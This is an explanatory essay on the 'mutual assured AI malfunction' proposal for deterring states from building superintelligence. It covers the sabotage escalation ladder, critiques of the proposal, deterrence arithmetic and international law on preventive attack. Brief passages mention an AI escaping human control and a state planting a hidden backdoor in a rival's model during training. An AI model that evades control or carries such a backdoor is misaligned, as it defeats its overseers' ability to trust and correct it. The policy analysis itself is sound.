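# Can Threats to Sabotage AI Projects Support Future AI Treaties?

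## What is sabotage-based AI deterrence, and how is it supposed to lead to a treaty?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop advanced AI. It is meant to keep governments from trying to dominate other countries through AI by making them expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 and named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen national economies and armed forces.

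In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors present it as a stalemate that arises once governments recognise how easily they can sabotage one another's projects, but they do not expect it to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) are more explicit about what should replace it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM published that September, they argue that deterrence can start from what each state can do alone and develop into a system of international verification, in which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Critics doubt that a stalemate built on threats can turn into an agreement, or think the threats would make one harder to reach.

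### Why governments would fear a rival's superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think one country's attempt to build it endangers every other country, whether or not the builders keep control of it.

If a state keeps control of its AI, it commands superhuman scientists and engineers. The authors worry less about any single weapon than about how quickly new ones would follow. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, say by crippling their infrastructure through cyberattack, but their nuclear deterrents would stay intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it could neutralise those deterrents too, for example by locating submarines and mobile launchers or shooting down any remaining missiles, so its rivals would survive only at its discretion. Promises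 of peaceful use would not help much, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American assurances would comfort Russia.

If the builders lose control of their AI, everyone is in danger, including the state that ran the project and its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja associate this risk above all with an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They also consider a recursion the most likely route to a sudden and decisive lead, so it is the main activity that MAIM is meant to deter.

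On this argument, a government can decide to stop a rival's project without knowing how it will turn out, because both outcomes threaten the government's survival. It is less clear how many governments will reason this way. Oscar Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives a probability of about 70% that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Delaney is unsure because even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before a rival noticed, and because Chinese officials may find the scenario too speculative to plan around.

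The proposal was also a response to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had suggested a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would easily spot such a facility and that China would not wait for it to succeed. MAIM is therefore as much a warning to the United States against racing as a plan for restraining China.

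### What the sabotage consists of

Sabotage here means any deliberate disruption of a rival's AI project, from covert interference to physical strikes. The paper calls this maiming and ranks its forms from mildest to gravest on an escalation ladder. If both sides know the ranking, a government that suffers a low-level attack can distinguish it from the start of a war, and the attacker can show that it is prepared to escalate.

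The bottom rung is espionage, which does no damage but lets a government learn what is happening and what it could target. Next is covert sabotage, which degrades a project without an obvious cause. Above that are overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical ("kinetic") attacks on them, and finally broader hostilities, including threats against non-AI targets. The authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They recommend that states expand their ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack so they don't have to resort to missiles.

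Sabotage-based deterrence assumes that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they are, and that this will be expensive to change. Above-ground data centres cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would be open to sabotage throughout the build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same regime, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage", and adds that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's project and has enough ability to disrupt it. On this account, the regime need not involve any actual attacks, because governments might police their own developers to avoid provoking one.

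### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as good air defences discourage a bombing raid. Punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as the destruction of the attacker's own cities. Most of the steps on the MAIM ladder rely on denial, because the rival would lose its AI project, or some months of progress on it, and little else. The steps near the top add punishment by threatening other assets.

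Mutual assured destruction deters by threatening punishment. Each superpower had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so neither could profit from striking first. The result was mutual vulnerability, in which each side can harm what the other values and neither can prevent it. MAIM also relies on mutual vulnerability, but not on retaliation. A nuclear power threatens to respond after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM a government acts before the AI it fears has been built. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point themselves, and complain that critics judge MAIM by standards meant for retaliation, such as whether the victim of an attack can tell who did it.

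Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but "preventive sabotage", the phrase in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fits better. A preemptive attack usually means one that answers a threat about to strike, such as an army massed at the border, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may grow later. MAIM is closer to prevention because Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years between the start of a recursion and the arrival of superintelligence. The label matters because governments have generally found preemption easier to justify than prevention.

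### The measures meant to keep it stable

Without safeguards, governments that expect to sabotage one another could end up at war through misreading or panic. The proposal therefore includes stabilising measures. A government can take some of these by itself, but others require some existing agreement between rivals, so treaties first become relevant here.

A government can, without any agreement, announce its red lines, the thresholds that will bring a response if crossed, and say which rungs of the ladder it is ready to use. The authors want this readiness to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja would also like rivals to hold talks to refine their red lines over time, but a state could start without these talks.

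A government can also decide where to build data centres without a partner. Hendrycks and colleagues advise putting large AI facilities far from major cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos during the Cold War, so that a strike would not endanger a city. But the government would be spending its own money so that a rival could attack its facilities with fewer deaths, and it may be reluctant to do that unless the rival does the same.

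It is harder to get states to limit hardening, which means making AI facilities or projects more difficult to observe, enter or destroy. If one side hardened its projects thoroughly, the other could no longer credibly threaten to sabotage them. Most projects are currently exposed because hardening is expensive. The authors worry that even rumours of a fortified site could set off a crisis, and they call for formal understandings between states not to build such sites. They compare these to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Such an understanding is effectively an agreement, because a state benefits from promising to stay exposed only if its rival promises the same.

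Transparency also requires agreement once it goes beyond what satellites and spies can collect. It is meant to let a state tell a destabilising project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots, so that the state does not attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. They also suggest inspections by AI, which they call speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI system would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility complied, whereas a human inspector might pass on trade secrets or classified material. The rivals would have to agree to let the system in, agree on which system to use, and trust that nobody had tampered with it.

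According to the paper, states can learn about each other's projects alone through espionage or together through verification, and they can halt projects alone through sabotage or together through joint off-switches. Governments already have the means to act alone, but the joint tools do not exist yet, and building them is roughly what a treaty would have to do. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this division between acting alone and acting together when they write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

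### A forecast and a recommendation

People arguing about MAIM have often talked past one another because its authors make two claims at once. Delaney separates them. The descriptive claim is that the United States will not develop superintelligence unilaterally, because of threats to sabotage its projects or because of actual sabotage. The normative claim is that the safest likely route to superintelligence is for the United States and China to increase their AI capabilities slowly, together, under the continued threat of sabotage, and that people of good will should try to bring this about. (Delaney casts the United States as the leader for simplicity. The roles could be reversed, and Russia might have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, having less chance of competing.)

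The descriptive claim rests on three premises. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence; given that expectation, it acts, and delays American AI by at least six months; and the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts these at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them:

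0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

A probability of one in four is far too low to justify calling MAIM the default, as its proponents do. The numbers are personal judgements and nobody should rely on them heavily, but breaking the argument into premises is useful because it shows how much has to go right even when each premise is more likely than not. The premises also affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and an American government that expected to back down might never visibly race.

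The forecast could come true in a world that no one would recommend, where repeated sabotage delays AI for years and the two countries never negotiate. Someone might also doubt that governments will behave this way unprompted and still want them to. The hope for a treaty belongs to the normative claim, but it relies on the descriptive one, since a threat that no government would carry out gives nobody a reason to open its data centres. In Delaney's wording, the two countries advance under a *continued* threat, so an agreement would moderate the sabotage regime without ending it.

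According to Delaney, whether that is desirable depends on three questions on which reasonable people differ: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without the extra time, and how much one values a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates.

### From threat to treaty

Hendrycks and his co-authors explain in several places how threats could lead to agreements, but they don't set out the steps in order. Their explanation can be arranged into five steps, and the main objections apply to different ones.

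1. Unilateral threat. A government lets it be known that it will disrupt a rival's bid for superintelligence, and prepares the means to do so. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat may not deter, because halting a programme costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage; they also call the threat "unilateral and coercive", and the related worry is that it would legitimise preventive attack.

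2. Shared vulnerability. The rivals acquire similar abilities, and each accepts that its own project is exposed. The objection is that they may harden their projects instead, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), although favourable to deterrence, includes a warning that if hardening ruled out everything except missile strikes the situation would become dangerously unstable.

3. Demand for transparency. Each side wants to see what the other is doing and to show that its own work is harmless. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's authors acknowledge.

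4. Verification. Agreed inspections and checks on the location of chips begin to supplement spying. The difficulty here, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, while no comparable method detects the harm an AI system might do before it does it.

5. Enforceable limits. The parties agree on restrictions, and the threat of sabotage stands behind them. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has no clear red lines, which leaves the limits without an obvious place to settle.

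Much depends on the third step, where hostility is supposed to start producing cooperation. The authors give two reasons for this. The first is leverage, where a state uses the threat of an attack to demand inspection from a rival that would otherwise refuse. The second is reassurance, where a state that wants to keep using and improving AI voluntarily opens its facilities so that nobody attacks them by mistake. Reassurance is more plausible for a government with nothing to hide. Only leverage would work on a government that is pursuing dominance, and its effectiveness depends on the strength of the threat.

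There is also a gap between the fourth step and the fifth. MAIM supplies a rough rule, that no state should undertake an intelligence recursion, but a working agreement would need a condition that an inspector could confirm or rule out on a given day. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the transparency created for the rough rule to make finer rules enforceable later. They put deterrence first mainly because wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations.

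### Two kinds of treaty

"Treaty" covers two quite different things in this debate, and an argument that supports one may do little for the other.

A treaty could aim to keep both sides vulnerable, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did. An AI version would forbid the parties to bury or fortify their data centres. It might also forbid them to interfere with satellites and other systems that monitor them from outside, as many arms control agreements do. It would not limit what AI systems can do. Fear of sabotage would still be the only restraint on the parties, and the treaty would maintain that fear by keeping their data centres open to attack.

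A treaty could instead cap AI development. The most commonly proposed limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives another example, a rule that computer code may make up no more than 5% of a model's training data and that the finished model must score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability. The reasoning is that a model cannot drive an intelligence recursion if it cannot program well or do AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft of a treaty that would cap AI development. Its parties would gather their AI chips into declared facilities, and international verification would let each party confirm that the others had done so.

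Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres located away from cities because they think someone might attack them. The 2025 agreement's drafters considered the same rule but left it out, partly because many data centres are already near cities and partly because they think a violator's facilities could probably be shut down without much collateral damage. They allow that other agreements might treat data centres as military sites.

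The two kinds of treaty also differ in how compliance is checked. A party to a vulnerability treaty has to verify that its rival has not excavated a large underground site, which satellites are good at detecting. A party to a capping treaty has to know what happens inside its rival's facilities. Nuclear history offers some encouragement, since the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced both kinds of agreement in 1972: the ABM Treaty and an interim freeze on the number of missile launchers. But launchers were large enough for each side to count by satellite, and satellites cannot measure the share of code in a training set.

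*Superintelligence Strategy* argues fairly directly for a vulnerability treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a capping treaty with enforceable limits, but a vulnerability treaty could work as intended for years without bringing a cap any closer.

### Main responses

- 13 March 2025: Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, published the first of the critiques listed here, eight days after the paper appeared.
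- 11 April 2025: David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), tested the proposal against the conditions for stable deterrence and looked for the changes it would need. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the piece gives the views of Abecassis alone.
- 14 August 2025: Jason Ross Arnold wrote on observability in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety funds.
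- 2025, before late September: Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy challenged the descriptive claim.
- 22 September 2025: Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety replied to the critics.
- 24 November 2025: Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, treated MAIM as an example of hype about military AI and set more cautious views beside it.
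- 9 December 2025: Delaney reviewed the literature to that point.
- Early 2026: Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, proposed mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.
- 27 April 2026: Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, proposed a strategy of resilience that would not disrupt American progress in AI.

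## Would the threat give a state anything to bargain with?

A government that wants to trade an end to sabotage for inspections or limits on AI needs its rival to expect sabotage if it refuses and to expect the sabotage to stop if it agrees. Most writing on MAIM concerns the first expectation. It matters for treaties because a government that thinks it could outrun or tolerate the sabotage has little reason to sign an agreement or comply with it afterwards.

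### Seven conditions for deterrence

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis drew up a checklist from the literature on deterrence and applied it to the United States and China, each of which would both make threats and face them. On his account a threat deters when:

1. the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the threatening state can monitor the red line;
3. it can communicate the red line clearly;
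4. its capability to carry out the threat is credible;
5. its will to carry out the threat is credible;
6. the cost it threatens, which Abecassis calls the threat's potency, outweighs what the rival would gain by going ahead;
7. the rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM does worst on the first three, because AI improves in small steps and no single step is an obvious place to draw a line. The other four determine whether even a perfectly clear line would be useful. He doubts the capability, questions the will to carry out any attack the victim could see, and thinks the potency is too low unless the threat extends beyond AI projects.

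He sees considerations on both sides of the seventh condition. It helps MAIM that governments are often risk-averse, since one might drop a project that would probably fail, even if the expected gain favoured continuing. But leaders who fear domination may accept risks they would normally refuse. Because private companies do most of the work, a government might also avoid interfering with them for fear of hurting its chance of winning.

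### Could sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay a determined project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could restore a version saved earlier. Malware that destroys hardware would have to reach chips of different makes held by different companies, and an operator who spotted it could cut the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles and drones.

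Rehman and two colleagues raised the same problem of coverage in a RAND commentary. According to a later summary by Mazarr, one of the three, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the basic threat is not credible.

This objection is serious only if an attacker needs to hit hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think far fewer would do. They cite the exposure of large data centres, and they believe a powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. How many targets an attacker would need to hit depends largely on whether a developer who loses one data centre can carry on in another. Wildeford and Delaney think this is getting easier as developers learn to spread training across sites.

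Cyberattacks are the preferred means of sabotage under MAIM. But *Against racing to AGI* observes that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. Severely damaging one chosen target seems hard even for a well-resourced state.

Delaney describes a subtler method, in which China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model during training, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be unable to trust the model with military work, even though the data centre was intact. This might prevent the military uses that a rival fears most, but it would not stop AI development.

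Abecassis also reports on tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments in an imagined crisis. In two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept building AI, only more slowly. He had not yet come across a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped development. He calls the sample limited, and the evidence is also weak because the effect of sabotage in a game depends on what the organisers and players assume about it. The exercises are more informative about how people react to sabotage, and the players who suffered it carried on.

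Slowing a project could still be enough if its lead is short. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. China could erase that lead by delaying the American project six months, but the lead would stay the same if each country delayed the other by six months, as the players in these exercises tended to do. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article also focuses on the gap between the two countries, and counts stealing a rival's model as a form of maiming because theft narrows the gap. The same commenter warns that if progress accelerates, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability. A delay that left the leader a few weeks ahead might then be useless.

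The threat probably also weakens over time. Algorithms and chips keep improving even if particular data centres are sabotaged, and *Against racing to AGI* concludes from this that developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without large data centres. A government that wants to trade its ability to sabotage for something better would have to do so while rivals still depend on a few conspicuous sites.

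### How much of nuclear deterrence carries over?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They find that sabotage of AI projects lacks four of them and that the other three are uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on acting first, not on retaliation or attribution. This answers some of the seven features but not all, as the last column of the table shows.

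| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Wildeford and Delaney on AI sabotage | Does it matter if sabotage comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of a weapon | Missing: AI progress is gradual | Yes |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Missing: projects may be secret or hard to interpret | Yes: a saboteur has to find the right project |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: attackers can imitate others | Not for deterrence |
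| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain | Very little |
| Retaliation almost always succeeds | Uncertain: developers can rebuild or move | Yes: the sabotage itself has to succeed |
| States rarely lose control of the weapons | Uncertain: an AI might escape control | Yes, but as a further motive for sabotage |
| Both sides understand all of this | Missing so far | Yes |

The last row is especially difficult for a new doctrine. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. An American president who had never heard of it would not slow AI development to avoid an attack that nobody in Washington expected.

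Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence does not require attribution. A developer might give up on a project because unknown saboteurs kept wrecking it, just as it might if the hardware were unreliable. But the developer could not negotiate with them. Secrecy therefore makes sabotage much harder to use in bargaining, even though it makes it safer to carry out. A government that offers to stop sabotaging projects has to admit, at least in private, that it can sabotage them. After the deal, its partner needs some way to tell whether an unexplained fault at a data centre was an accident or a breach.

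### Would a government dare to carry it out?

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM's threats is that the target can deter the sabotage. They point to the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who ordered a cyberattack on an American AI project might therefore risk nuclear war, and a missile strike would probably be riskier still. China might decide that attacking was more dangerous than accepting the chance of American domination.

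Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings from American generals for a different purpose, to show that vague threats can deter. Nobody knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack. If the warnings have protected the grid, they might also protect a data centre, particularly one that the government had declared critical to national security, which would be a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's argument.

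The danger of retaliation varies with the kind of sabotage. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller describes three ways a state could avert attacks on its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. It can make the attacks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the potential attacker something better than attacking. The editors note that threats to retaliate are least credible when an attack is limited or deniable, as cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations often are.

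This helps MAIM's defenders somewhat, because a government could use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder without much fear, but Abecassis expects attacks at that level to cause only delay. A missile strike would do more damage, but the victim would know who launched it. Delaney adds that China seems unable to strike the American mainland with long-range missiles that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear.

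The escalation ladder may make it easier for a government to show resolve. Abecassis and Delaney both suggest that a government could start with small attacks and work upwards, so that its rival takes it seriously before anything drastic happens. Warnings alone might not be enough, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and Delaney thinks the United States might mistake a real one for a bluff. The hope was that the threat of attack would make attacks unnecessary, but if a few are needed to make the threat believable, they would come before the bargaining and might make agreement harder to reach.

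Timing also weakens the threat. In Mazarr's summary of the RAND critique, a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, which would give it something like a veto over the rival's policy. A government close to success would therefore have reason to agree to talks and then drag them out. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to last months or years, which would leave a rival time to act, but negotiating a treaty often takes years too.

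### How strong would the threat have to be?

Rehman and colleagues object that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. Because the sabotage might fail, the state would have little reason to halt voluntarily, even if its rival were able and willing to attempt it.

A small calculation shows when this objection is decisive. Let G be what a government expects to gain by winning the race, C what it loses if saboteurs stop its project, V the value it places on holding back, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. If the government races, it gets G with probability 1 − s and loses C with probability s. It holds back only if racing is worth less on average than restraint:

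(1 − s)G − sC < V

Solving for s gives the minimum chance of success that the threat needs:

s > (G − V) / (G + C)

The figures in the next table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | G | C | V | s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs the state its project and little else | 100 | 10 | 20 | 73% |
| The attacker also threatens other assets | 100 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
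| Holding back costs as much as being stopped | 100 | 10 | −10 | 100% |
| The state holds back while its rival races | 100 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| Both states hold back | 100 | 10 | 60 | 36% |

In the first row, the government holds back only if it sees nearly a three-quarters chance that its rival will attack and the attack will succeed. If an attack would have an 80% chance of succeeding, the government would have to think its rival about 91% likely to attack.

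The second row shows what Abecassis means by potency. A threat against other assets raises C, so a less reliable threat is enough. But it also moves MAIM from denial towards punishment, which strategists often consider more escalatory and less stable. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to include such threats, because a delay alone is a small loss to risk for a chance at world dominance.

The third row represents the RAND objection. When V equals −C, the minimum is 100%, whatever the value of G. A state that loses its programme whether it stops or is sabotaged should gamble on the sabotage failing. A heavier punishment would change this, because the state would then lose more by being attacked than by stopping. If V stays at −10 and C rises to 60, the minimum falls to 69%.

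There is also an answer to the RAND objection that needs no heavier punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a rival would turn to safer ones. A government that gave up recursion could keep its data centres, its researchers and most of the economic benefits of AI. V would then be well above −C, and the objection would lose most of its force. It remains strong against using sabotage threats to bring about a complete halt.

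By the same reasoning, a state making a smaller demand can rely on a threat that is less likely to succeed. Suppose the threatened state would keep a value of 80 if it admitted inspectors and went on developing AI under observation. With C at 10, the threat would need only about an 18% chance of success. This is the most favourable case for MAIM as a source of leverage, although Abecassis objects that the argument is circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when to make the threat. The value of 80 might also be too high, because a state that expects inspectors to pass on the locations of its most valuable equipment would see more to lose in admitting them.

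All of these quantities are beliefs. James Fearon, in another essay in the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. A government that agreed with Fearon would put G lower and be easier to deter. With G at 50, the first row's 73% becomes 50%. But a rival that also agreed would have less reason to attack. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, even if they are wrong.

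### Why the threat needs an offer

The rival's conduct changes V more than anything else in the table. The required chance of success drops from 91% when a state holds back alone to 36% when both do, because neither then has to fear that holding back will let the other win.

*Against racing to AGI* contains a set of illustrative payoffs that show the same pattern. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a race between them is worth 1 to each, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Racing alone is worth 4 on one estimate, which falls to 3 once one doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The paper does not apply these numbers to sabotage, but they fit easily into the inequality if being stopped is worth the same 0 as being left behind:

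- If the rival holds back, and racing alone is worth 4, sabotage must have more than a 25% chance of success. If racing alone is worth only 3, no threat is necessary.
- If the rival races, nothing short of certain sabotage will deter.

A government that gives in to a threat without an offer accepts the worst outcome available to it. If the state making the threat also offers matching restraint, even a rather unreliable threat might be enough to keep both sides to a bargain. Several writers reach similar conclusions through other arguments. Abecassis ends by calling for research into deterrence that includes inducements and credible promises to share benefits. Mueller lists technology-sharing and transparency as ways to make attack less attractive. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But a China alarmed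 enough to use sabotage would probably also accept limits on itself, which would make an American government more willing to settle.

The offer must also be believable. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the competition between the United States and China as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Cooperation produces the highest economic growth in this model, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. If the model is accurate, a promise to stop sabotaging is worthless because the government that makes it would gain by breaking it.

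In the RAND model, competition gets worse when the same governments meet repeatedly, even though each could punish the other's last betrayal. AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes also make it worse. Real governments may not face these incentives, however, and the payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* lead to a different conclusion. Once racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, racing is no longer the better choice in every case, because a government gains nothing by racing when its rival holds back. Governments in that position would need reassurance about each other more than threats.

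### If the rival races anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence. They argue that escalating sabotage would help even against a rival determined to build it at any cost. The sabotage would signal growing alarm and show that worse could follow. It would also make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the rival to spend money and effort on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If the rival kept fortifying its sites and refusing to negotiate, other governments would know it was determined to continue and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

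Delay is valuable because it gives researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to negotiate. But they might not use the time this way. A government that has just lost a training run to sabotage may spend the next six months planning how to retaliate.

The argument from signalling is weaker. A state may protect its data centres because it wants to dominate its rivals, or because its rivals have begun attacking them. If sabotage prompts the fortification, it is weak evidence of what the state intended beforehand. Fortification also makes the next attack less likely to succeed, which lowers s and weakens whatever leverage the threat provided. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that few governments would go that far, since they doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a robust response. That may be true, but it assumes that the threat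 is credible.

### What the 25% estimate covers

Delaney's figures of 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to about 25%, take many of these doubts into account.

The middle figure combines will and capability, because the second premise is that China acts and causes a delay of at least six months. China is unlikely to trust the United States to respect its sovereignty after gaining overwhelming power, and few things matter more to a government than sovereignty. But China may fear escalation, or may expect to keep up by copying and stealing American models. The premise also fits poorly with what MAIM is meant to achieve. If the United States slowed down because it took the threat seriously, and China never had to attack, the premise would be false even though the threat had worked.

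The third premise is that the United States backs down. Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage over China. An American president could also present a slowdown as a response to safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than giving in. But hawks might win the argument in Washington, or development might continue in protected sites despite the attacks.

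From the American side, the first two figures imply about a 42% chance that China would both want to stop the project and manage to delay it by six months. With the invented values in the table, that chance would be too low to deter the United States if China offered nothing in return, but just high enough if China also held back. The comparison is loose because a six-month delay might not stop a project and the real values of G, C and V are unknown.

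The 25% is the probability that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer, not the probability of a treaty. Delaney treats as a separate question whether such a regime would survive for the years or decades that careful development might take. Delaney expects that to depend on verification, because without it each government would be under pressure to break out in secret before the other did.

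## Does threatening sabotage legitimise preventive attack?

A threat of sabotage could bring a rival to the negotiating table and still be a poor basis for a treaty, because both governments would first have to accept that preventive attacks are permissible. Training a large AI model breaks no international law. Private companies do most of this training and sell much of what they make to civilians. Under MAIM, a foreign government may still attack them because of what their models might become and what their own government might then do with those models. The objection is that a treaty that grew out of such threats would continue to permit these attacks.

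Permission for preventive attacks would be hard to confine to AI. If the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive advantage justifies an attack, a state could make the same case for attacking the rival's chip factories or its missile defences, which affect nuclear deterrence more directly than a language model does. Governments already stretch the law of self-defence to cover future threats. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin invoked self-defence, arguing in part that Ukraine would become a threat later. If powerful states openly accepted preventive sabotage of AI projects, the next such claim would seem more legitimate.

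Preventive attack is less troubling in one way when the target is a nuclear weapons programme. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so a government that objects to a new bomb can often point to a broken promise, even if that does not entitle it to attack. The Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. No country has promised not to build superintelligence. An attacker also could not easily limit itself to the military part of a rival's AI industry, because the military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

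A treaty does not automatically endorse the threats that preceded it, and the objection goes too far if it assumes otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty when each could annihilate the other, and nobody took it to make a nuclear attack lawful. An AI treaty could even withdraw any permission to sabotage that earlier threats had created, if the parties agreed on who would judge violations and promised not to sabotage each other in the meantime. The danger of legitimising preventive attack is greater in the years before a treaty exists, and under a treaty that still relies on unilateral sabotage for enforcement.

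### What the law allows

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, states may not threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. There are two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Council can act before a danger is imminent. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, so it will not authorise an attack on their AI projects, and a government that wants to use force without the Council's authorisation has to rely on Article 51.

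Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defence. Some read Article 51 literally and say it must. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy at West Point, takes this broader view, which the International Court of Justice has never endorsed.

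The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

MAIM does badly on this test. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja allow for a recursion leave time for deliberation, and an escalation ladder exists to give governments a choice of means. More basically, the test concerns an imminent armed attack, and a training run is not one. Even after superintelligence arrived, someone would have to decide to use it against another country.

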